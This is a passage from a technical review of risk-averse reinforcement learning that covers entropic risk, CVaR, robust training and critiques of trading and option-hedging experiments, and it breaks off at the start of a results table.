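As τ grows, the multiplier approaches R minus the average reward, and subtracting the average is a standard way to reduce variance in policy gradients. Nass and colleagues conclude that their gradient automatically has lower variance than the basic method. This is true in the limit, but it is true of the sampled estimate only if the program adds the constant τ to the multiplier. Without it, each multiplier at high temperatures is close to −τ, and these large terms cancel only approximately in a finite batch. Nass and colleagues do mention that subtracting a further baseline can reduce the variance.

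At low temperatures, the exponential weighting causes the variance. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective number of episodes is about exp(−s²/τ²) times the actual number. This is 37% at s = τ and under 2% at s = 2τ, so a few episodes with very low rewards determine the update, and the next batch may push the policy in a different direction. The program also has to estimate J from sampled episodes, which brings back the batch bias.

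Risk aversion can also reduce exploration. Nass and colleagues studied a one-dimensional problem in which the policy draws a number from a normal distribution and receives a penalty equal to the number's distance from zero. Risk-averse updates always narrowed the distribution, because random trials produce some bad results. They warn that a policy may therefore stop exploring before it finds a good solution.

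### Blindness to success

Training on CVaR can fail more completely. The usual CVaR policy gradient keeps only the worst fraction α of episodes and multiplies each one's g by R − q, where q is the reward cutoff for that fraction. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can discard the episodes the policy should learn from, which they call "blindness to success".

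Their main test is a maze with a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32. The short route passes a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random, exponentially distributed number of points, averaging 32. The short route scores higher on average, but a longer route around the guard scores higher in the worst 5% of episodes.

Early in training, about 70% of episodes took the short route and 10% the long one. Under CVaR training, the policy soon learned to avoid the guard, and the long route's share rose to as much as 50%. But none of the long-route episodes were among the worst 5%, so they never affected an update. After about 10 updates, the worst 5% in most batches consisted entirely of episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target. These all had a return R of −32, equal to the 5% quantile q, so R − q was zero and the gradient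 vanished.

Larger batches do not solve this. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β > α of episodes ties for the lowest reward, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most n × exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, the chance is below one in ten million over a million updates.

The remedy, CeSoR, first trains on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions cause low rewards and produces them more often. Here, those conditions are a guard that appears frequently and imposes a large penalty.

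| Training method | Mean reward | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The method needed both the sampler and the gradual schedule. With only the sampler, training still missed the long route. With only the schedule, the policy learned the short route and had stopped trying the long one by the time the objective became risk-averse. Annealing the temperature of a soft minimum could cause the same failure. The sampler also requires control over the conditions, which is possible in a simulator but not with historical market data.

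Later work has confirmed the problem but only partly solved it. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) also found vanishing gradients in a simple maze, and suggests that starting from a policy trained on average return may avoid them. Greenberg and colleagues had found that starting this way only encouraged the short route in their maze.

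*Return Capping* keeps every episode but reduces any reward above a cap to the cap. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) prove that this gives the best CVaR policy if the cap equals that policy's value-at-risk, which the program has to estimate during training. In a harder version of the maze, without the 32-point limit on step costs, all six of their runs found the long route, while none of the six runs with the ordinary CVaR gradient reached the target. The result depended heavily on the minimum allowed cap. In the mazes, setting this minimum to the theoretically correct value worked worse than setting it much lower, because the policy settled on the short route before discovering the long one.

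Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a term that learns from all episodes by estimating quantiles of future reward. In their maze, this method found the cautious route on all ten seeds, while return capping missed it on at least one and the ordinary CVaR gradient failed again. The ordinary gradient did produce a cautious policy when they used it to balance a pendulum, though it learned slowly. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start.

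### Whether the soft minimum is also blind

The soft minimum can still provide a gradient when the CVaR gradient is zero. Suppose 90% of episodes score −32 and 10% reach the target by the long route and score 2. The CVaR gradient at 5% is zero. At τ = 10, the soft-minimum multipliers are 9.6 for the successful episodes and −1.1 for the others, so the policy moves towards the long route. The successful episodes have the higher multiplier at any positive temperature, although the multipliers shrink as τ decreases.

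The update can still treat failure and success almost alike while disasters remain in the batch. Early in training on the original maze, a batch of 400 episodes contains about 56 payments to the guard, and the largest payment in each batch averages about 148 points. An episode with this payment scores around −138 and receives almost all the weight at τ = 10. The multiplier is then 9.9 for standing still, which fails, and 10.0 for taking the long route, which succeeds. The update should distinguish the two better once the policy avoids the guard, provided that it still sometimes takes the long route.

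A higher temperature τ would help. The maze's payments are exponentially distributed with a mean of 32 points, so the average of exp(payment/τ) is finite only if τ is above 32, and its variance is finite only if τ is above 64. At τ = 80, the soft minimum is about 0.4 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the objective favours the long route, which is the right one, and still separates success from failure. These figures are calculated from the maze's rules and the reported mean rewards, not taken from a training run.

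Taking the soft minimum over conditions instead of single episodes avoids much of the problem. If each window is a simulator setting scored by its average reward, the adversary puts more weight on settings with an expensive guard. Within each setting, an ordinary policy gradient still compares good episodes with bad ones, so the long route gets credit in the settings where the guard is expensive. This method requires several episodes per setting, and it gives no direction for improvement when every episode in a setting fails equally badly.

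## Applying entropic risk to trajectories and simulator settings

A soft minimum over single runs and one over simulator settings guard against different failures. A policy can do badly because of bad luck, because its designer was wrong about how the system behaves, or because conditions change.

### Luck, unknown dynamics and regimes

Luck is the randomness that remains when the dynamics (the rules by which actions change the world) are fully known. Researchers often call it aleatoric uncertainty, and they call ignorance of the dynamics epistemic uncertainty. Unknown dynamics, such as a robot's true mass, are fixed, so the policy only ever faces one of the possible values, though the designer does not know which. Regimes change over time, so a policy used for years will face several.

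Suppose a robot has to cross a floor that is equally likely to be dry or icy. It could use any of three policies:

- A fast gait always scores 3 on a dry floor and −1 on ice. If the floor ices over halfway, it scores 1.
- A shortcut through a busy corridor scores 4 or −2 with equal probability, whatever the floor does.
- A self-calibrating gait tests the grip in its first few steps and then fixes its stride. It scores 2 on either floor, but if the floor ices over halfway, the robot falls and scores −4.

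| What the soft minimum covers (τ = 1) | Fast gait | Shortcut | Self-calibrating gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on a known floor, averaged over dry and icy | 1.00 | −1.31 | 2.00 |
| Dry or icy floor, with luck averaged out | −0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Dry, icy or changing floor, with luck averaged out | −0.04 | 1.00 | −2.91 |

The fast gait is vulnerable to the unknown floor but not to bad luck, while the opposite is true of the shortcut. The self-calibrating gait looks best unless training includes runs in which the regime changes partway through. If every simulated floor stayed the same throughout a run, lowering the temperature would not reveal the gait's weakness to such changes.

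### The Bellman recursion for entropic risk

When the worst case includes chance events within a run, the objective depends on the total reward over many steps. Dynamic programming simplifies such problems by working backwards from the last step, so that each decision needs only the value of the next state. Entropic risk can be optimized this way because it has a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next.

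Let R_t be the total reward from step t onwards, and define the value of state s as V_t(s) = −τ log E[exp(−R_t/τ)]. Suppose the policy takes action a, receives reward r(s, a) and reaches a random next state s′.

1. The total reward is r(s, a) + R_{t+1}, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(−R_t/τ) = exp(−r(s, a)/τ) × exp(−R_{t+1}/τ).
2. For a given next state, the average of exp(−R_{t+1}/τ) is exp(−V_{t+1}(s′)/τ), by the definition of V.
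3. Averaging over next states gives exp(−V_t(s)/τ) = exp(−r(s, a)/τ) × E[exp(−V_{t+1}(s′)/τ)].
4. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ gives the value of action a. The best policy chooses the action with the highest value:

V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − τ log E[exp(−V_{t+1}(s′)/τ)] }.

Each step therefore adds the immediate reward to a soft minimum of the next states' values, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation uses their average.

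### Time consistency

A risk measure is time-consistent if a plan judged best today is still judged best tomorrow, whatever happens in between. EVaR lacks this property.

Suppose a policy receives 10 if it wins a coin toss. If it loses, it has to choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 3 or −1 with equal probability. EVaR is taken at α = 0.5 and written for rewards, so higher is better. Before the toss, planning to gamble has an EVaR of 0.26 and planning to take the 0 has an EVaR of 0, so gambling is better. After a lost toss, the gamble has an EVaR of −1, so taking the 0 is better.

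The reversal happens because the adversary in EVaR has a single budget for the whole run. Before the toss, the adversary uses part of it to move weight from the 10 to the outcomes of a lost toss. Recalculating after the toss restores the full budget, which is enough to put all the weight on −1.

With entropic risk, the possible payment of 10 adds the same term to both plans' exponential averages, so it doesn't affect which plan is better. Gambling is better both before and after the toss if τ is above about 1.64, and worse both times if τ is lower. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) attributes this to the tower property, by which the entropic risk of a total equals the entropic risk of its conditional entropic risks. Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the total, only the entropic family has this property, with the mean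 and the minimum as its limits.

Reapplying EVaR or CVaR at every step, called nesting, also restores consistency, but it changes the objective. For example, suppose a trajectory has five independent rewards, each normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The worst 10% of totals average −3.9, but nesting the same CVaR over the five steps gives −8.8. The nested value is lower because it counts a bad result at every step as if that were no rarer than a bad result at one step.

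### What discounting changes

Many reinforcement-learning problems discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ below 1. The ordinary Bellman equation accounts for this with one extra factor of γ. With entropic risk, discounting also changes how cautious the objective is at a given temperature, because multiplying scores by γ has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by γ.

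Hau and colleagues therefore use a temperature of τ/γ^t at step t. With γ = 0.99, the temperature is 2.7 times its starting value after 100 steps and about 150 times after 500. The policy becomes less risk-averse over the run, and its best action in a given state can depend on the time step. The original plan remains optimal if later decisions use these higher temperatures, but restarting the calculation at the original τ may give a different plan.

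For endless tasks, they plan with entropic risk up to step T and then switch to the policy that maximises the average. The loss from switching is at most γ^(2T)Δ²/(8τ), where Δ is the range of possible total rewards. With γ = 0.95, Δ = 20, τ = 1 and T = 100, this is less than 0.002.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, instead keep τ fixed and apply the soft minimum at every step. The resulting policy doesn't depend on the time step, but the objective is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted total. They think the choice depends on the application. Controlling the risk of the total is easier to interpret, but it can let a policy enter dangerous states. Applying the soft minimum at every step discourages this, but may be too cautious.

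A task that ends by itself may not need discounting. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) finds optimal policies for undiscounted total rewards that do not depend on the time step, for both entropic risk and EVaR. Under entropic risk, discounting is also not equivalent to a chance of termination. A reward of 10 discounted by 0.9 is worth 9, and a 90% chance of receiving 10 has the same average, but at τ = 1 the entropic value of that chance is only 2.3.

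### Solving EVaR through entropic problems

EVaR has no Bellman equation of its own, but it is the highest value of SoftMin + τ log(1−α) over all temperatures τ. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising over both policies and temperatures, in either order. Hau and colleagues use dynamic programming to solve the entropic problem at each temperature in a grid, then keep the policy with the highest value of that sum. They need a grid because the best value can have several peaks as the temperature varies.

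In the coin-toss example, the best temperature is about 3.05, and the policy gambles after a lost toss. It keeps to the original plan because its temperature was fixed at the start.

They tested the method on five small problems at α = 0.9, estimating each policy's EVaR (higher is better) from 100,000 simulated runs of 100 steps.

| Method | Machine replacement | Gambler's ruin | Inventory 1 | Inventory 2 | River swim |
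|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaR through entropic problems | −6.73 | 5.34 | 67.4 | 189 | 303 |
| The same, without raising τ over time | −10.00 | 4.17 | 64.6 | 188 | 217 |
| Average reward | −6.53 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 186 | 300 |
| Nested EVaR | −10.00 | 4.61 | 0.0 | 164 | 217 |

The method clearly beat average-reward training on gambler's ruin and the first inventory problem, but only slightly on two others. On machine replacement, average-reward training did better by 0.20. An exact EVaR solution would do at least as well as any other policy, so this difference must come from approximation or simulation error. The method typically solved 20 to 50 entropic problems and took between 1 and 6 seconds, while average-reward training took at most 0.2 seconds.

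Solving for each temperature on a grid repeats work, because nearby temperatures often lead to the same policy. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove that a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many optimal policies across all temperatures. Their algorithm finds the temperatures at which the best policy changes, such as 1.64 in the coin-toss example. A user can then compare the resulting policies by CVaR or by the probability of falling below a chosen total, without interpreting τ.

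### How much data a low temperature needs

These methods assume known dynamics. When a program has to learn the dynamics from samples, the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially as τ falls.

In work first released in 2025, Mortensen and Talebi gave the first bounds for the discounted problem with a fixed τ at every step. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. The effective horizon, H = 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. They prove that, for a given accuracy and number of states and actions, the number of samples needed for the hardest problems is at least proportional to τ² exp(H/τ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With H = 10, halving τ from 2 to 1 raises this bound 37-fold, and halving τ again raises the bound another 5,500-fold.

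The guarantee for their own algorithm grew as exp(2H/τ), which left a large gap. In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* reduced the exponent to H/τ by analyzing the same algorithm more closely. The remaining gap for estimating action values is a factor of about H².

*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies learners that must play whole episodes of fixed length. Its upper and lower bounds on sample complexity both grow as exp(G/τ), where G is the largest total reward an episode can produce. A 100-step task with a single reward of 1 at the end has G = 1, so it can be far easier than other tasks of the same length.

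Rare failures can make up much of the exponential average. If an episode loses G with probability p, the failure adds about p exp(G/τ) to the average, so it matters once p is around exp(−G/τ). With G = 10 and τ = 1, this is about one episode in 22,000. A training run of only 1,000 episodes will probably not include this failure, even though it strongly affects the objective.

This gives a rough lower limit for the temperature, equal to the range of the scores divided by the natural logarithm of the number of runs. For a range of 10, the limit is about 1.4 with 1,000 runs and 0.7 with a million. The bounds describe the hardest problems, so a lower temperature may work on an easier one, but the data may not show whether the problem is easy. A soft minimum over simulator settings usually needs less data, because averaging several runs at each setting narrows the range of scores.

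There is no simulator to query when the only data is market history. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies learning from a fixed dataset, where some states and actions may have little or no coverage.

### Training for unknown dynamics

Entropic risk can cover chance outcomes and unknown dynamics together, but the result depends on how long each draw of the dynamics stays fixed. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the dynamics model is redrawn independently at every step, and proves that the problem then reduces to ordinary entropic control with the average model.

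An unknown that stays fixed for a whole run is much more dangerous than one that changes at every step. Suppose a motor is equally likely to be strong or weak, and earns +1 per step when strong and −1 when weak, for 100 steps. If its strength is redrawn at every step, the good and bad steps largely cancel, and the soft minimum at τ = 100 is −0.5. If its strength is fixed for the run, the total is 100 or −100, and the soft minimum is −43. A designer who redraws a simulator's mass or friction at every step may therefore train a policy for a much milder problem than the real one.

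*EPOpt* (2016) avoids this problem by keeping the settings fixed within each run. But it selects the worst runs, and a run can be among the worst because of either bad luck or the unknown dynamics.

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, separate uncertainty about the dynamics from chance variation in returns. They estimate from data how probable each model of the dynamics is, sample several models, and compute the policy's average return under each, which averages out the chance variation. Training then maximises the overall average while keeping the soft minimum over models above a chosen threshold. This resembles DeePM's mixed objective, except that the weight on the soft minimum is adjusted during training to meet the threshold.

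They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, a task in which chance plays no part once the physical parameters are known. Training that was averse only to risk from chance produced returns with as much variance as ordinary training. Their method cut the variance by more than half while keeping nearly the same average return. In an inventory problem with uncertainty from both chance and unknown parameters, the two approaches performed similarly.

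The printed gradient has a sign error. It multiplies each model's contribution by 1 − (λ/τ) exp(−score/τ), which gives weak models less weight than strong ones. The correct factor is 1 + (λ/τ) exp(−score/τ).

Kim and Sreenath's method, Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO), works at two levels. It reweights a set of simulators and also reweights the possible next states within a run, each under its own KL budget. Kim and Sreenath compared it with four alternatives:

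- PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm
- PPO with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator settings without favouring the hard ones
- *EPOpt*
- RARL, which trains the policy against a second learned policy that applies disturbances

On the simulated walker, RAPO roughly matched PPO within the training range and kept higher returns than all four alternatives outside it. PPO's returns collapsed there, RARL was unstable and *EPOpt* was overly cautious.

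The harder task was to fly a drone so that a load hanging from its cable followed a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test doubled both maximums, to 0.5 kg and 1.0 m, and doubled the range of random forces.

| Method | Crashes in test conditions | Tracking error in test conditions (cm) | Tracking error in training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
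| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| *EPOpt* | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's tracking error rose by only 1.8 cm, and it lost almost no performance in the training conditions. The errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed often look better. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so either the rates include more flights or some are wrong. A method with a true crash rate of 12% would have an 8% chance of no crashes in 20 flights.

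Both tasks keep the main physical parameters fixed during each run, so they test robustness to unknown dynamics and, for the drone, to random forces. They provide little evidence about regimes that change during a run.

### Maximum-entropy learning is a different objective

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning sounds similar to entropic risk, and it also has a temperature. It maximises the average reward plus a bonus for random action:

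average of [reward + temperature × entropy of the policy's action probabilities].

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In maximum-entropy learning, the best achievable value for a single decision is a soft maximum over the policy's actions, whereas entropic risk takes a soft minimum over outcomes the policy does not control. Raising the temperature in maximum-entropy learning makes the policy more random, while raising τ in entropic risk makes it less cautious.

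Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that for any positive temperature, CVaR level and chosen amount, there is a problem in which the entropy bonus lowers CVaR by that amount. For example, suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10.9 or −9.1 with equal probability, averaging 0.9. A policy trained to maximize average reward always takes the first action. With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, the policy takes the second action 47% of the time, and the worst 10% of its results average −9.1. Moving the second action's two rewards further apart while keeping their average the same makes the drop in CVaR arbitrarily large.

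Their printed CVaR formula averages the highest returns instead of the lowest, but this example confirms that the result holds for the lowest. The theorem also allows the chosen amount to be negative, so an entropy bonus can raise CVaR in other problems. The bonus therefore does not reliably increase or decrease risk aversion.

Acting randomly can still make a policy more robust. Ashlag and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus is equivalent to guarding against a particular set of changes to the rewards. In a simulated grid with small, scattered obstacles, policies trained with the bonus reached the goal more often than policies trained without it. But no bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly represent a worst case over changed dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot affect the total, so the correct bonus would be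 zero for every policy, but an entropy bonus would still favour more random policies.

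## What trading and portfolio experiments show

Most trading experiments test an objective on a single historical period, so an improvement has to be large to be distinguished from chance. DeePM gives the most direct evidence on the soft minimum because Wood and colleagues trained the same network with and without it.

### DeePM's design and results

DeePM trades 50 futures and currency contracts using only their daily closing prices. Wood and colleagues trained it on data from 1990 to 2010, tested it on the next five years, then added those years to the training data and retrained. They repeated this to get test results for 2010 to 2025.

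For each version of the model, they trained 50 copies from different random seeds, kept the 25 with the highest validation Sharpe ratios, and traded the average of their positions. Averaging lowers trading costs by canceling some of the trades on which the copies disagree, so they deducted only half of the estimated costs during training, but all of them in the test. The estimates range from 0.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for S&P 500 futures to 15 for orange juice. They rescaled every return series to a volatility of 10% a year so that the drawdowns are comparable.

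| Version | Sharpe before costs | Sharpe after costs | Maximum drawdown | Average holding period (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.29 | 0.93 | 16.0% | 7.1 |
| No soft minimum | 0.79 | 0.68 | 13.0% | 18.4 |
| Soft minimum at τ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 15.5% | 6.9 |
| Soft minimum at τ = 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 16.7% | 8.1 |
| Full costs in training | 0.81 | 0.70 | 16.4% | 19.0 |
| No costs in training | 1.17 | 0.56 | 32.1% | 4.9 |
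| All 50 seeds averaged | 1.06 | 0.86 | 14.7% | 10.7 |

For comparison, holding all 50 contracts at equal risk had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50. The Momentum Transformer, an earlier trading network trained with the same halved costs, reached 0.66.

In experiments by Wood and colleagues, leaving trading costs out of training lowered the Sharpe ratio after costs by 40%. Removing the soft minimum lowered it by 27%, and removing the network's map of economic links between assets lowered it by 15%. They conclude that the choice of objective matters more than any other component, but the treatment of costs had a larger effect in these results.

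### Whether the gain could be luck

Over 16 years, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, as large as the gap between 0.93 and 0.68. The standard error of the gap is smaller, by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two versions' returns, which Wood and colleagues do not report. At a correlation of 0.6, the gap is 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. At 0.9, it is 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence if this were the study's only comparison.

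The differences between temperatures are weaker evidence. The full model beat τ = 1 by 0.08 and τ = 0.05 by 0.10, which are differences of only 0.7 and 0.9 standard errors even assuming a correlation of 0.9. Averaging all 50 seeds instead of the best 25 changed the result by 0.07, about as much as changing the temperature did. Differences this small cannot confirm that an intermediate temperature is needed, although Wood and colleagues say the results do.

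The comparisons also start from what the paper calls the best-performing specification. If it was chosen for its results in the test years, luck in those years would make the full model look better than every variation on it. τ and λ (the weight on the soft minimum) were chosen using validation data, though.

The full model's reported t-statistic of 3.69 tests only whether its average return after costs was above zero. The version without the soft minimum also passes that test, with a t-statistic of 2.70. Against the passive portfolio, the full model's t-statistic is 1.85.

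### Drawdown and slow trading

The version without the soft minimum had the smallest maximum drawdown of any strategy in the study. This is surprising because a worst-regime objective should help most in bad periods, and because at equal volatility a lower Sharpe ratio usually comes with deeper drawdowns.

Wood and colleagues attribute the result to "inertia". A network can raise its Sharpe ratio by reducing volatility instead of increasing returns, and they argue that without the soft minimum, DeePM learned a slow-trading portfolio that avoided trading costs and mostly followed the market. It held positions for an average of 18.4 days, compared with 7.1 for the full model, and its correlation with the passive portfolio was 0.62, compared with 0.52. In their view, the soft minimum forces the model to trade actively to protect its results in bad periods.

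The explanation fits these figures, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. If the soft minimum mainly frees the network from a poor solution, it improves optimisation, and the gain should appear in the average result, as it did. A maximum drawdown depends on one episode, so the difference between 13.0% and 16.0% is weak evidence about the tail either way. Sharpe ratios for the worst test quarters would be more informative, but Wood and colleagues do not report them for either version. They credit the soft minimum with keeping performance positive after 2020, but their table of results for 2020 to 2025 omits the version trained without it.

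Training with the soft minimum but charging full trading costs produced almost the same portfolio as removing the soft minimum, with a holding period of 19.0 days and a Sharpe ratio of 0.70. Part of the soft minimum's effect may therefore be to offset a cost penalty that discourages trading too strongly. Training without the soft minimum at a quarter of the estimated costs would test this, but the study includes no such run. Models trained without a soft minimum may not always hold positions for long. The Momentum Transformer's listed settings do not include one, and it held positions for only 5.0 days on average, though it differs from DeePM in other ways too.

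Faster trading also makes the gain depend on the cost estimates. Estimated costs lower the Sharpe ratio by 0.36 for the full model and by 0.11 for the version without the soft minimum. If real costs were twice the estimates, both versions would have about the same Sharpe ratio, 0.57.

### What the adversary contributed

Wood and colleagues report two different settings for τ and λ, so it is unclear which adversary produced the main result. Both temperatures, τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, are below the noise threshold. If the program compared all 64 windows together at τ = 0.2, noise alone would give a single quarter nearly all the adversary's weight.

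At that setting, the soft minimum is almost the hard minimum, so lowering τ to 0.05 should barely change it. But the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.83. If the main model did use τ = 0.2, most of that drop probably came from chance in training and testing, and it shows roughly how much results can differ between two nearly identical objectives in this experiment.

At τ = 1, noise alone would reduce the effective number of windows from 64 to about 8, so the adversary is still strong, although Wood and colleagues describe this setting as closer to a simple average. The experiment therefore has no soft-minimum run close to an average. All three temperatures beat the version without the soft-minimum term by 0.15 to 0.25, so including the term seems to matter more than its exact temperature.

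The experiments don't include a run that adds the plain mean of the window Sharpe ratios to the pooled ratio. Such a run would have the same form as the full model but no adversary. If it also reached about 0.85, most of the benefit would come from scoring windows separately rather than from emphasizing the bad ones.

It is also unclear how a term with λ = 0.1, which accounts for only about 9% of the total window weight, could change trading so much. One possible explanation is gradient noise. If the gradients of the 64 windows are mostly independent noise, their average is about one-eighth as long as a single window's gradient. A soft minimum that puts all its weight on one window adds a vector one-tenth as long as that window's gradient, so it is nearly as long as the average. The term may therefore work partly by adding noise that moves the policy away from the slow-trading solution, as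 smaller batches might. Replacing the soft minimum with the Sharpe ratio of a randomly chosen window at each step would test this.

Averaging over seeds also makes the soft minimum's effect harder to interpret. The best single seed trained with the soft minimum reached 0.72, only slightly above the 0.68 for the 25-seed average trained without it. Wood and colleagues give no single-seed result without the soft minimum, so the term could improve each policy, or it could make the policies differ more and increase the benefit of averaging them.

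### Searching for programs on the worst 30% of years

Yang and colleagues built TradeGrad, which uses a worst-period objective to search for trading programs. A language model reads several earlier programs and their test results, describes what is wrong with one of them, and rewrites it. The system then scores the new program on each calendar year, takes the mean of the lowest 30% of those scores, and adds the program to its archive. Each search could try up to 100 programs.

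The experiments included searches in both the Chinese and US markets for programs that pick individual shares and for programs that time the whole index. The tests covered roughly the last two years of data, ending in 2025, and the results are averages of three runs.

| Setting | Sharpe: TradeGrad / index | Annual return: TradeGrad / index | Maximum drawdown: TradeGrad / index |
|---|---|---|---|
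| Chinese share picking | 1.63 / 0.97 | 28.0% / 17.7% | 12.2% / 15.7% |
| Chinese index timing | 0.87 / 0.97 | 8.2% / 17.7% | 8.6% / 15.7% |
| US share picking | 1.07 / 1.26 | 6.1% / 20.8% | 3.9% / 18.9% |
| US index timing | 1.32 / 1.26 | 12.4% / 20.8% | 7.8% / 18.9% |

TradeGrad had a smaller drawdown than the index in all four settings, but a lower return in three of them and a lower Sharpe ratio in two. Its objective should produce roughly this result, since each yearly score rewards a small drawdown as well as a high return. TradeGrad also had the highest Sharpe ratio among the strategy-design methods in every setting, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the worst-30% objective, because most of the competing methods searched for the highest Sharpe ratio over the whole period and also used different search procedures.

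To isolate the effect of the objective, Yang and colleagues kept the search procedure and changed only how it scored programs. They ran this test on Chinese stock picking, where TradeGrad had its largest lead over the index.

| Objective used in the search | Sharpe | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 30% of years | 1.63 | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Worst 30%, without the penalty for rare trading | 0.73 | 10.4% | 12.7% |
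| Mean of all years | 0.44 | 6.1% | 18.7% |
| Whole period | 0.77 | 13.1% | 16.9% |

The full objective did much better than either kind of average, but most of its lead disappeared without the penalty for trading too rarely. The whole-period objective is described as the one used for the test score, which has no such penalty. The closest comparison is therefore between the worst-30% objective without the penalty, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.73, and the whole-period objective, which had 0.77. In that comparison, focusing on bad years did not improve the Sharpe ratio, but it reduced the drawdown from 16.9% to 12.7%.

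The penalty may matter more with the worst-30% objective than it would alone, because a policy can easily avoid losses in bad years by hardly trading. Adding the same penalty to the whole-period objective would show how much of the gain comes from the combination.

The uncertainty is also larger than the published standard deviations suggest. Yang and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 ± 0.17 for the full objective, but the 0.17 measures only how much the three searches differed. All three used the same two years of market returns, and a Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard error of about 0.7. The full objective's lead of 0.86 over the whole-period objective is about 1.4 standard errors if the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.6, and 2.7 if the correlation is 0.9.

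As in DeePM, the largest differences involve how often the strategy trades. Neither experiment held trading frequency constant while changing how much weight the bad windows received.

### CVaR and extreme losses in option hedging

Option hedging suits tail-risk objectives because its purpose is to limit losses. A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. The seller can offset part of the risk by holding some of the asset, but has to adjust that holding as the price moves. In deep hedging, a neural network chooses the holding each day.

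In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) trained a policy-gradient agent to minimise CVaR in a simulated market for S&P 500 and volatility contracts. The agent's network predicts quantiles of the return distribution, and training uses the average predicted loss in the worst tail. Fewer than two of 32 randomly sampled quantiles would fall in the worst 5% on average, so a controller draws more from the tail. A separate safety filter then adjusts each proposed trade as little as possible to keep it within limits on position size and trading speed.

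Zhang reports smaller tail losses with similar typical performance, and no breaches of the hard limits whenever the filter could find a trade that met all of them. The filter is designed to choose such a trade, so the absence of breaches in those cases is almost guaranteed. The printed CVaR integral mistakenly averages the smallest losses, but the sampled formula beside it correctly uses the lowest returns. Zhang lists the lack of tests on real market data as a limitation.

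At higher confidence levels, even a simulator produces few useful examples. Among 50,000 simulated paths, only 50 are in the worst 0.1%, and an ordinary estimate of CVaR at that level ignores the size of every other loss. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use less extreme losses to estimate the far tail:

1. Choose a threshold u between the 80th and 99th percentiles of the losses, using a statistical test of fit.
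2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
3. Calculate CVaR from the fitted distribution as u + σ/(1−ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s is the share of losses above u divided by the share in the target tail.
4. Differentiate this expression with respect to the policy's parameters, keeping u fixed, and update the policy.

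If 5% of losses exceed u and the target is the worst 0.1%, s is 50. The estimate is u + 4.9σ when ξ is close to zero and u + 8.7σ when ξ is 0.2. Because the estimate depends heavily on the fitted shape ξ, the method removes some of the noise from rare losses but relies on a model of the tail.

Such tails are also a problem for the soft minimum, because the average of exp(loss/τ) is infinite at every temperature if ξ is above zero. A finite sample still gives a finite entropic risk, but the value depends on the largest loss in the sample and grows with the sample size. CVaR remains finite as long as ξ is below 1.

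Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on a simulated share that starts at 100 and jumps sharply, usually upward, about once every ten years. The agent hedges a call with a strike of 140 over 63 trading days, so most paths are harmless and a few are very costly. They trained one network on the ordinary CVaR estimate and another on the fitted-tail estimate, both at the 99.9% level, with the same paths and settings. They then tested both networks on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths with option payoffs in the top 0.1%.

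| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Fitted-tail CVaR |
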